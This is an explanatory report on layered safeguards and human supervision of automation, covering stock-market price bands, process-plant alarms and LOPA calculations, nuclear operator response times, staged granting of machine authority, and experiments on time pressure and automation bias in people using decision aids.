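The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the single-stock price bands, which are run by a committee of US exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator. Two data processors calculate a reference price for each stock from its trades over the previous five minutes. If that price is $25 and the band is 5%, the stock can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best bid reaches the upper band or the best offer reaches the lower one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the order at the limit. If they do not, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and the bands for larger stocks double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

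In 2025, stocks reached this limit state 97,195 times, and 10,763 of those led to a pause. In the other 89% of cases, the order at the limit was gone within 15 seconds, so the short wait avoids many needless pauses. The counts do not show how many of the 10,763 pauses prevented harm.

The market-wide breakers work on the same principle but are much less sensitive. The law firm Sidley's summary, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), notes that they also cover off-exchange trading in these stocks. The 7% and 13% levels can each halt trading only once a day and not after 3:25 p.m., while the 20% level applies all day. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, ties the downside limits on its equity index futures to the same three levels, according to the broker StoneX's guide, *limit up limit down*.

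These exchange controls respond only to prices, so they cannot stop a firm from building up a dangerous position. A runaway program could ruin its owner by buying a heavily traded stock without moving the price by 5%. The bands also follow the market, because they are set around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If a large stock fell steadily by 1% a minute, that average would stay only about 2.5% above the latest price. The stock would lose 26% in half an hour without reaching its lower band, even allowing for some delay in updating the reference price. Because the bands stop only sudden jumps, somebody still has to watch for errors that build up gradually.

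### Alarms, trips and relief valves

Process plants arrange their protection in a similar order. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces the layers from an international standard for the process industries. The innermost layer is a process designed to make accidents less likely. The next layers are the basic control system, alarms with an operator to respond, automatic trips, and mechanical protection such as relief valves, which open under excess pressure. The outer layers limit the damage and organise the emergency response.

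The refining-industry magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) explains that a process going wrong reaches the alarm setting first, then the trip setting and finally an unsafe state. The settings determine how long the operator, and then the automatic trip, has to act. Suppose a stuck valve makes the level in a tank rise by one percentage point a minute, with the alarm set at 75%, the trip at 90% and overflow at 100%. The operator has 15 minutes after the alarm to prevent the trip, and the trip then has ten minutes to stop the flow.

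A common rule of thumb is to allow the operator about 20 minutes to respond. The designer could provide this time by lowering the alarm setting to 70%, but the alarm would then sound more often in normal operation. Raising the trip setting to 95% would also give the operator 20 minutes, but would leave only five minutes for the trip to work.

Engineers use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much protection a plant needs. They estimate how often an initiating event occurs and multiply that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* explains that this multiplication is valid only if analysts follow rigid rules about what counts as a layer, and that the result is then accurate to about an order of magnitude. It still recommends the qualitative judgement of a hazard-analysis team for most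 scenarios.

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* applies four general tests to decide whether an operator's response to an alarm can count as a layer of protection. The response must be specific to the hazard, auditable, independent of the other layers and dependable. In practice, analysts usually want an actual alarm rather than a reading on a screen, someone always present to hear it, a written procedure, training and 20 minutes to respond.

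*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails on one demand in ten. Exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in 100, but no lower. The alarm equipment must be reliable enough to support whichever figure the analyst uses.

*Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023) gives an example with a distillation column that loses its cooling water four times a year. A fire follows only if the column's design cannot withstand the loss (probability 0.004), the operator fails to respond to the alarms and stop the process (0.15), the relief valve fails (0.1) and the escaping material finds a source of ignition (0.3). The expected frequency of fires is

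4 × 0.004 × 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.000072 a year

or about one in 13,900 years. The column's design contributes most of the protection. Without the operator, the figure would be about one fire in 2,100 years.

The credit given to the operator also determines how reliable the automatic trip has to be. Suppose the company will tolerate one fire in 100,000 years and adds a trip to reach that target. The trip can fail about one in every seven times it is needed if the company counts the operator, but no more than one in 48 if it does not. An optimistic assumption about the operator therefore leads the company to install a less reliable trip.

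We can check that assumption with the response-time formula. With the spread from the earlier examples (σ = 0.8), an operator with 20 minutes available will be late 10% of the time if the median required time is about seven minutes. For the operator to be late only 1% of the time, the median must be about three minutes. Both figures assume that an operator who responds in time does the right thing.

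Operators may find it hard to respond as quickly in a real process upset as they do in a drill. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) points out that operators almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm sounds, and that analysts cannot predict what the rest of the process will be doing. An operator who needs three minutes to respond to a single alarm may need much longer when it is one of 50.

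### The first half hour in a nuclear plant

Nuclear designers avoid relying on operators to respond quickly. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the current guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says safety systems should cope with fast faults for about 30 minutes without help from operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives examples of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. The association of Western European nuclear regulators also uses 30 minutes, but it counts from the event that starts the fault, whereas ONR counts from when operators receive an indication of it.

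ONR chose the figure as a simple rule that makes designers provide large enough automatic systems, such as enough cooling water to last without anyone opening another valve. It did not derive the figure from measurements of how long operators take to respond. ONR reasons that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand what is happening.

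Suppose a crew needs 20 minutes to diagnose a fault and plan its response, and eight more to carry it out. The designer cannot count on the crew to start the response before the 30-minute mark, so the earliest credited finish is 38 minutes. The latest time at which the safety system can start working and still bring the plant to a safe state must therefore be later than 38 minutes. If diagnosis and planning take 40 minutes, that time replaces the 30-minute minimum and the credited finish moves to 48 minutes.

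Half an hour may not be enough for a difficult diagnosis. The slowest crew in the harder version of Massaiu's steam-generator exercise needed longer. ONR itself warns that time is never the only influence on operators and may not be the main one.

The rule has exceptions. Older plants can rely on operators acting sooner if the licensee justifies it and shows why automation is not reasonably practicable. An analysis may also assume a faster response from a crane driver already controlling a load, because the fault is obvious and the right action is always to stop. The 30-minute figure applies only to deliberately conservative analyses. Analysts who estimate the overall probability of an accident use their best estimate of the crew's response time.

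Operators can still act during the half hour. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, or restore one that has failed, but the design should not let them disable a system that is responding correctly. This arrangement suits a safeguard whose worst error is failing to act.

### Widening a machine's authority as evidence accumulates

Staged authority can also mean extending a machine's powers step by step. A new system may begin with a silent trial, in which it makes decisions on live data but nobody sees or follows them. It may then give advice, and later act under supervision.

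A silent trial is safe, but it leaves much of a closed-loop controller's behaviour untested. If the silent controller would have given more drug than the anaesthetist did, nobody learns how the patient would have responded or what the controller would have done next. Simulation can partly address this. The FDA describes tests in which a computer models both the patient and the device, and others that connect a simulated patient to the real hardware. It expects developers to check such models against data they did not use to build them, and animal or clinical studies may still be necessary.

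A silent trial also cannot reveal complacency or automation bias, because nobody receives the system's advice or supervises its actions. The following tests for each step apply the FDA's recommendations and the models of overrides and response times.

| Step | Evidence that should permit it | Evidence that should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial to advice | Few missed events and few false alarms on local cases | A rise in either kind of error, or a change in patients, markets or equipment |
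| Advice to supervised action | Users reject enough of the wrong advice without rejecting much of the right advice | Users follow wrong advice that they had time to check |
| Supervised action to wider limits | Supervisors deal with real and planted faults within the available time | Late interventions, unexplained fallbacks or supervisors who have lost the skill to take over |

Simple arithmetic shows how much evidence a step may need. If a system makes n independent decisions without a harmful error, there is 95% confidence that its harmful error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 decisions without a harmful error. An insulin pump makes that many in 11 days, but decisions about the same person are not independent, so a trial needs many wearers.

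Withdrawing authority from a machine requires much less evidence than granting it. If the true rate of harmful errors were one in 1,000, three or more would occur in the first 300 decisions only about 0.4% of the time. A hospital that saw this many should suspend the system rather than wait for the other 2,700 decisions. But suspension is safe only if staff can still do the work, so they need to keep practising after the machine takes over.

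Changes to a system can make earlier evidence less relevant. The FDA gives the example of dosing rules that researchers tested with hourly infusion adjustments. A controller that applies the same rules more often may affect patients differently. Its guidance also tells manufacturers to watch for changes in drugs and in parts from other suppliers.

The US price bands were introduced in stages, although without a silent phase. The SEC approved them as a pilot in May 2012 and made them permanent in April 2019. The LULD Plan Operating Committee reports each year on how often they take effect, and its review of 2025 found no need to recalibrate them. The committee then prepared a proposal for overnight trading, which the existing bands do not cover, using data from alternative trading systems that already operated at night.

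Nasdaq and NYSE Arca were due to open their overnight sessions on 6 December 2026, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) reports price limits four times as wide as the daytime band for larger stocks. Wider limits allow more ordinary movement without a pause, but they also let an error move the price further before trading pauses. Data from other trading systems can help set the limits, but only overnight trading on the exchanges themselves will show how well the limits work.

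### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several layers makes sense only if they fail independently. *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) describes an analysis of ten storage spheres that supply a set of pumps. An operator has to watch the level and switch spheres before one runs low. The analysts gave no credit to the low-level alarm on the same indication, because it was part of the cause. If the indication is wrong, both the operator and the alarm will miss the problem. The analysts would consider an alarm from the separate safety system, which left more than 60 minutes to switch, provided the operator acted quickly enough.

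A shared sensor can remove most of the benefit of a second layer. Suppose an operator fails to respond to one alarm in ten and a trip fails on one demand in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on one demand in 1,000. But if half of the trip's failures come from a sensor that also feeds the alarm, both fail on about one demand in 180.

The same problem can arise at a bedside. If a ventilator's oxygen controller and the nurse's display use the same sensor, a falsely high reading will both reassure the nurse and cause the controller to reduce the oxygen. In a trading firm, a position limit may rely on the trading program's own record of its trades. If the program stops updating that record, it can keep buying without triggering the limit.

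HSE recommends physically separating protective systems and using different technologies for each. It also warns about shared power supplies, maintenance procedures and staff. Two separate sensors give little extra protection if the same technician calibrates both wrongly.

Analysts using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) usually credit an operator only once, because alarms that depend on the same person can fail together. Suppose a designer counts two alarms as separate layers, each with a 10% chance that the operator fails to respond. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of missing both. But if the operator is too tired or busy to respond to anything 8% of the time, the chance of missing both is at least 8%, even though the failure rate for each alarm is still 10%.

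A supervisor's readiness to take over may also depend on how reliably the machine has been working. A clinician who has watched a device work perfectly for six hours is likely to respond more slowly to its failure than a volunteer who has just sat down and expects a fault. Tests of whether people can take over should therefore include long uneventful periods and other tasks for the supervisor to do. If engineers test only alert volunteers, they could end up relying on the supervisor more than is safe.

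## Experiments on time pressure and automated advice

In most experiments on time pressure, volunteers look at a picture for a few seconds, see a decision aid's advice and give an answer, sometimes more than 200 times in an hour. Researchers can use this setup to test whether a shorter deadline makes people follow the aid more often. Doing so is not always a mistake, because a rushed person may be less accurate than the aid. The harm comes from accepting wrong advice, so researchers have to measure that separately.

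A simple model shows why. Let p be the person's accuracy alone, a the aid's accuracy, and d the share of decisions on which the person simply adopts the aid's answer. If the person picks those decisions at random, the accuracy of person and aid together is

da + (1 − d)p

Deferring to the aid more often raises the accuracy of the final decisions if the aid is more accurate than the rushed person, and lowers it if the aid is less accurate. But the person and the aid together cannot be more accurate than the better of the two unless the person has some skill at telling which advice is wrong.

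### Reliable aids and hard targets

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. They varied the time pressure and the aid's reliability. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. The extra dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance suffered under time pressure when the aid was less reliable.

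The model reproduces this pattern. Suppose a hypothetical person is right 80% of the time without a deadline and 65% with one, and defers to an automated aid on 30% of decisions without a deadline and 90% with one. The deadline raises joint accuracy from 84.5% to 92% if the aid is 95% accurate, but lowers it from 74% to 60.5% if the aid is 60% accurate.

A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), found that time pressure helped less with easy targets than with hard ones. In the earlier work, people with plenty of time had tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and matched or outperformed it. The smaller benefit with easy targets also fits the model, since a rushed person who can still spot an easy target has little to gain by deferring to the aid.

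*The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) found a similar dependence on reliability at even shorter exposures. Sixty people looked for a knife in luggage images shown for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. Aids that were 90% reliable helped them tell dangerous bags from safe ones, but aids that were 60% reliable did not. The more helpful aid, which marked an area to search, raised the accuracy people eventually reached but did not reduce the time they needed to reach it.

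### Advice before or after the person's own look

If advice comes first, a rushed person may never form an independent opinion. People start from the first piece of information they get and adjust from there, which psychologists call anchoring. With little time, they may stop adjusting too soon.

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin, examined the order of advice in two luggage-screening experiments. People inspected X-ray images for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the advice came before the image, and the shorter time hurt performance with or without an aid. In the second, people inspected the image before seeing the advice and deciding, and the shorter time hurt only those without an aid. Rice and colleagues had found that time pressure improved overall performance with their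 reliable aid, but it did not in either of these experiments. Because Rieger and Manzey tested the two orders in separate experiments, the comparison between them is weaker evidence than a single experiment that assigned people to one order or the other.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, assigned online participants to conditions at random. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its accuracy was 70%, counting the inferior medicine as half correct. Some people saw the recommendation and a short explanation from the start, and others saw them only after giving a first answer. The time pressure was mild because people could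 keep working after the 60-second countdown ran out and turned red.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the AI's advice before answering adopted 51% of its wrong or inferior recommendations without a timer and 56% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who answered before seeing the advice adopted fewer, 37% without a timer and 42% with one. But participants who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare.

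The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people either a timer for the whole 20 minutes or no timer. This time, people who saw the advice first accepted significantly more bad recommendations under time pressure than without it. They also accepted more than rushed people who answered before seeing the advice. But average accuracy was similar for both orders, and rushed people finished sooner when the advice came first. In the first experiment, the timed puzzles took 39 seconds on average with the advice first and 56 with it second. Making people answer before they see the advice may therefore make decisions take much longer.

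The order does not always matter this much. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports three experiments with a 93%-reliable aid. The experiments varied the timing of the advice, among other things, and performance was similar throughout. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders in X-ray diagnosis, and according to Swaroop and colleagues, time spent on the task did not differ between the two orders.

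The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is shortened. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time for the first look and the time for the final decision. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision, while the effect of time for the first look depended on the task. People may form only a weak opinion of their own if the first look is short, and they may have no time to take in the advice if the final stage is short.

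### How much people look when they are rushed

Someone who agrees with an aid may have checked its advice or accepted it without checking. To tell the difference, the Berlin researchers recorded how much of the image each person inspected. They covered the image and let people uncover only a small window at a time with the mouse.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure reduced people's sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image both when rushed and when aided, so they were following the aid without checking thoroughly.

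Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found that an automated aid did not protect people against the effects of time pressure. They gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to look for a gun or knife in each bag, with an 85%-accurate aid for half the bags. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five, and the aid did not change the size of this drop. The researchers saw no sign that rushed people relied on the aid more. They suggest that their deadline was milder than those in the earlier drone research, and that people had little reason to rely on this aid. Participants were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it.

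Overall accuracy does not distinguish missed weapons from false alarms. In each block of 60 bags, 30 of which held a weapon, the aid missed one weapon and raised eight false alarms. People with five seconds to answer missed about 15% of the weapons, averaged over bags with and without the aid, compared with about 3% for the aid itself. If a missed weapon is much worse than a needless bag search, rushed screeners should have relied on the aid's warnings more than they did. Some of the misses were late answers, which the experiment counted as "no threat".

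### Two seconds to compare two faces

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested whether rushed people accept more of an automated system's errors. They recruited 129 people online to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw 26 pairs for two seconds, 26 for five and 26 for ten. After the photographs disappeared, the participant answered without a time limit, saw a simulated facial-recognition system's answer and then answered again. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its answers came from a real system that had made no mistakes on these faces, so the researchers reversed six of its closest calls, two for each viewing time.

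| Viewing time | Accuracy of first answer | Accuracy after advice | Halfway between first answer and system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% |

The advice helped most when people had the least time, adding 14.8 percentage points after a two-second look and 12.2 after a ten-second look. People also changed their answers more often after the shorter look (on 17.7% of pairs, compared with 14.8%), which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the advice.

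Much of that increase can be explained by people's first answers being worse after a short look, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. The system therefore contradicted them more often, which gave them more occasions to switch. The last column of the table shows how accurate people would have been if they had adopted the system's answer on a random half of the pairs (d = 0.5 in the model). Their actual accuracy was within half a point of this for all three viewing times. Rushed people may have been more willing to defer when the system disagreed with them, but the difference was small. In the baggage experiments with the 93%-reliable aid, the model in which people deferred half the time was also the closest to what they did, among those the researchers compared.

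Hua and colleagues also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors when rushed. On the pairs the system got wrong, its advice lowered people's accuracy by 44% after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. This looks like the predicted effect, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because each person saw only two errors for each viewing time and some had already answered those pairs wrongly. Detecting a rise from 31% to 44% with 80% power would take about 210 initially right answers for each viewing time, if the answers were independent. Judging by the published figures, Hua and colleagues had little more than half that number.

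An initial experiment with the same aim used an easier face test. It also found no significant effects, although the pattern of results matched the predictions. The researchers think participants were too accurate on their own for the advice to make much difference.

Participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. The published counts imply that when the system contradicted them, they switched about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. Their confidence in their own answers had a larger effect, as they switched on roughly 30% of the answers they had called guesses but only 7% of those they had called definite. These rates were almost the same for right and wrong advice. The photographs were gone by the time the advice appeared, so participants could not look again. The experiment therefore measures how people weigh advice against a memory and provides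 little evidence of how well they check it.

### Pathologists against a countdown

Evidence from professionals is scarce. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists and just over half with more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a routine task that helps determine whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

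The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far each final estimate had moved towards the AI's. If I is the expert's initial estimate, A the AI's and F the final one, then

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would have a reliance score of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. An earlier analysis by the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports almost the same figures, 0.49 and 0.55, but apparently from the same 560 assessments, so it is not an independent replication.

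This measure can count ordinary inconsistency as reliance on the AI. The experts had made their initial estimates two weeks earlier, and people who repeat a difficult estimate seldom give the same number. An expert who ignored the AI but said 25% the second time would still score 0.25. If a countdown makes estimates less consistent, it could raise the score without increasing reliance. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the change was ordinary inconsistency.

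To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert correctly judged whether a sample was above or below 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing, and then switched to the AI's side when it was wrong. This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280 each). In 29 other cases, an expert who had been wrong switched to the AI's side when it was right. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but more of the experts' switches to its side of the threshold were harmful than helpful.

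In these 38 cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent, though neither claim is secure. They did not report a significance test for the difference in error size, and with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in five. The equal frequencies are also compatible with a real difference of about four percentage points in either direction.

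### Person and aid against the aid alone

In both of Rieger and Manzey's sets of experiments, people with a highly reliable aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hua and colleagues found the same for all three viewing times. People scored 78.9% overall, compared with 92.3% for the system.

In the face experiment, excessive distrust of the system caused more errors than excessive trust, which is the usual worry about automation. About three quarters of the errors that remained after the advice were on pairs that the system had judged correctly, where people had kept their own wrong answers. Their final answers were wrong on about 17% of the pairs that the system judged correctly, and right on about 27% of those it misjudged.

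Under the break-even rule for overrides, giving the person the final say is worthwhile at those rates only if an uncorrected system error does at least about seven times as much harm as a wrongful override. A border agency might consider letting an impostor through that harmful, but probably not stopping an honest traveller for a second check.

People sometimes outperform the aid. In the first alien experiment, those who had the AI's advice on every puzzle scored between 72% and 75% with or without a timer, compared with 70% for the AI and less than 60% for people alone. A group that got advice on only some of the puzzles did not beat the AI, scoring 70% without a timer and 65% with one. The puzzles came with complete rules, so a patient participant could check the AI's advice, and the AI was wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile. The face matchers had neither advantage, because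 they no longer had the evidence and their system seldom erred. People seem to have difficulty combining a machine's judgement with their own. Hua and colleagues note that combining independent human and machine judgements statistically can outperform both, which fits the results of Berger and colleagues.

### Why the results conflict

| Task and time | Accuracy of aid | Reliance when rushed | Wrong advice when rushed |
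|---|---|---|---|
| Drone targets | High or low | Rose | Performance fell with the less reliable aid |
| Weapons in luggage, 5 or 10 seconds | 85% | No sign of a rise | No separate measure |
| Alien puzzles, 60-second countdown or none | 70% | Measured only for bad advice | People accepted more in one of two experiments, when the advice came first |
| Faces, 2, 5 or 10 seconds | 92.3% | Rose, largely because of more disagreements | No significant rise |
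| Tumour cells, 10-second countdown or none | Good on about half the images | Rose | Equally frequent, perhaps larger errors |

People are most likely to rely more on an aid when the deadline leaves them much less accurate than the aid. This was true for hard drone targets, but less so for the luggage screeners with an 85%-accurate aid, who did better without it. Researchers who vary the deadline without reporting how accurate people are alone at each deadline cannot tell whether an increase in reliance is sensible or harmful.

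The experiments also use different measures. The number of changed answers rises when people initially disagree with the aid more often, even if they are no more willing to change their answer when they do. A measure of movement towards the advice can detect small shifts that do not cross a decision threshold, which is one reason the pathologists could rely on the AI more without making more threshold errors. Overall accuracy combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, and the benefit is usually larger when the aid is good.

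Researchers interpret the same body of work differently. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey as finding less reliance under time pressure. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites the luggage experiments among the evidence that time pressure may cause over-reliance. Both interpretations are possible because poor performance under a deadline can come from accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice.

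The evidence that rushed people accept more wrong advice is therefore weaker than the evidence that they rely on advice more. The best support comes from Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, in which the AI was fairly inaccurate and so gave people many chances to accept wrong advice. However, some of that advice recommended a medicine that worked but was only second-best, which a rushed person might reasonably accept.

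Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, add some support from a different kind of task. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25, and according to Salatino and colleagues they caught fewer of its errors. Accurate aids rarely give wrong advice, so researchers who want a realistic aid need many more participants or trials to measure how often people accept wrong advice, the error that matters most.

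### From images to wards, trading desks and control rooms

These experiments resemble image reading more than other hospital work. But Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit. Hua and colleagues cite earlier face-matching research in which a time limit for a whole batch did more harm than a limit for each pair. Experiments that use a countdown may therefore underestimate the effect of a busy day.

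Time pressure can also greatly reduce doctors' accuracy when they work unaided. In *The PERFORM Study*, obstetrics and gynaecology residents answered 73.2% of questions correctly without time pressure but only 49.6% under time limits. Language models that took the test separately fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. The models' lead grew from less than four percentage points to almost 18, which strengthens the case for deferring to them when time is short. But the residents never saw the models' answers, so the study cannot show which, if any, they would have followed.

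A bigger obstacle is that half the bags held weapons and half the face pairs showed different people, whereas most real alarms are meant to detect rare events. In the 2021 luggage experiment, 29 of every 37 warnings from the aid (78%) were right. If only one bag in 1,000 held a weapon, the same aid would be right about once in every 280 warnings. A screener who had learned how rarely the warnings were right would treat them very differently from a volunteer who had not. The experiments also provide little evidence about omission errors. The aid in the luggage experiment missed only two weapons per participant, both late in a block, and the researchers did not separately report how people responded to these misses.

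Trading alerts may give people as little time as the experiments do, but the task is different. The trader in the runaway-program example has five seconds to stop a process that otherwise continues, and the loss grows during that time. A volunteer who runs out of time gets one answer wrong and moves on to the next. The experiments still suggest that a person with only a few seconds will do little independent checking, which supports using preset limits.

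Nuclear control rooms differ even more from the conditions in these experiments. Massaiu's crews spent many minutes on each steam-generator fault, working as a team with changing instrument readings and written procedures. None of the experiments varies time on that scale. Operators can check a second instrument or ask a colleague, as a nurse can go and look at the patient. This gives them ways to catch wrong advice that the face matchers lacked, but each check uses some of the available time. Better displays may not solve this problem. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, making the automation more transparent helped people use it more accurately but did not offset the effect of the shorter deadline.

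The carry-over in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment may matter in all three settings. If people keep hurrying after time pressure ends, a busy spell could affect how carefully a supervisor checks advice in the quiet hour afterwards. Five-minute blocks of puzzles are weak evidence about a 12-hour shift, but a hospital or plant could test for carry-over with its own staff.

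## Experiments on reliability, expertise and how much the machine does

People also follow wrong advice when they have no deadline. Psychologists in Berlin studied this using a spacecraft simulation that gave supervisors time to check every automated diagnosis and recorded whether they did.

### A wrong diagnosis on a simulated spacecraft

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until one of nine faults occurred, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. An alarm then came on and a clock showed how long the fault had lasted. The student had to find the cause and order the matching repair, which took 60 seconds, while controlling the affected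 part by hand. A wrong repair order left the fault in place. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared at random about twice a minute.

Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had one of three aids, all of which diagnosed the fault. The simplest aid did nothing more, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

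To measure checking, the researchers hid the instrument readings. Students had to click on a reading to see it for ten seconds, so the log recorded which readings each student had viewed before ordering a repair. The researchers had worked out in advance which steps would confirm each diagnosis. Simple faults needed two readings, harder ones needed three or four, and the hardest needed two readings and two test adjustments to the system. The checking score was the proportion of these steps that the student completed.

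All the students had learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test. Those with an aid knew it was very reliable but not perfect, and had instructions to check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly. Students with an aid repaired almost all of these at the first attempt, compared with about 91% for those without one. The students with an aid completed 93.5% of the necessary checks.

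The aids' next diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 students using them followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The aids were still useful overall. If students kept following wrong diagnoses at that rate, an aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before its users made as many errors as students without one.

Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

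In a second experiment, with 88 students and the most automated aid, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation just after each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had skipped necessary checks. The other five had opened all the readings, but four could not report them correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only the fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, and this student followed it anyway but could not give a clear reason.

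Deliberate deference, the strong form of automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' account, was therefore rare here. The four students who failed to take in the contrary evidence do not fit the weak form either, because they did look at it. A hospital or plant that audits supervisors by logging which screens they open would count these four as having checked.

A systematic review of 74 studies from health care, aviation and computing found that automation bias was a robust effect, but its size evidently varies a great deal even within one task. The rate of commission errors for a first failure was 43% in the first experiment and 20% in the second, and earlier experiments with the same task had found between 21% and 75%, so designers have no single rate to plan with.

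### Sleepy supervisors checked more

The Berlin group tested whether tired supervisors check less. Its 32 engineering students each worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis late in the second session, which took place at night for half the students. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 at night.

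The sleepy students completed 97% of the necessary checks and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 92% and 19.6 seconds during the day. They seem to have known they were impaired and compensated for it. As a result, they responded more slowly to the side task and rated the work as more effortful. Those with the most automated aid also had more trouble at night when they had to manage faults by hand again.

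The result suggests that alertness alone does not make people check, but it does not justify longer shifts. The students lost one night's sleep, the work was fairly quiet, and with 16 people in each condition the size of the difference is uncertain. The extra three seconds would be trivial in most plant emergencies, but they would matter to the trader in the runaway-program example, who has only five seconds.

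### Does more automation make failures worse?

The most automated aid in the first spacecraft experiment brought the largest benefits. Students using it ordered the correct repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for users of the other two aids, although all three gave the same diagnoses. The students with the most automated aid saved part of this time by checking less. On the hardest faults, they tended to read the instruments but skip the test adjustments.

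In the last part of the experiment, everyone worked without an aid. Students who had used the two less automated aids controlled the oxygen better than they had at the start, thanks to practice. Those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than at the start. They could still diagnose faults, and had lost practice only in the work the aid had done for them.

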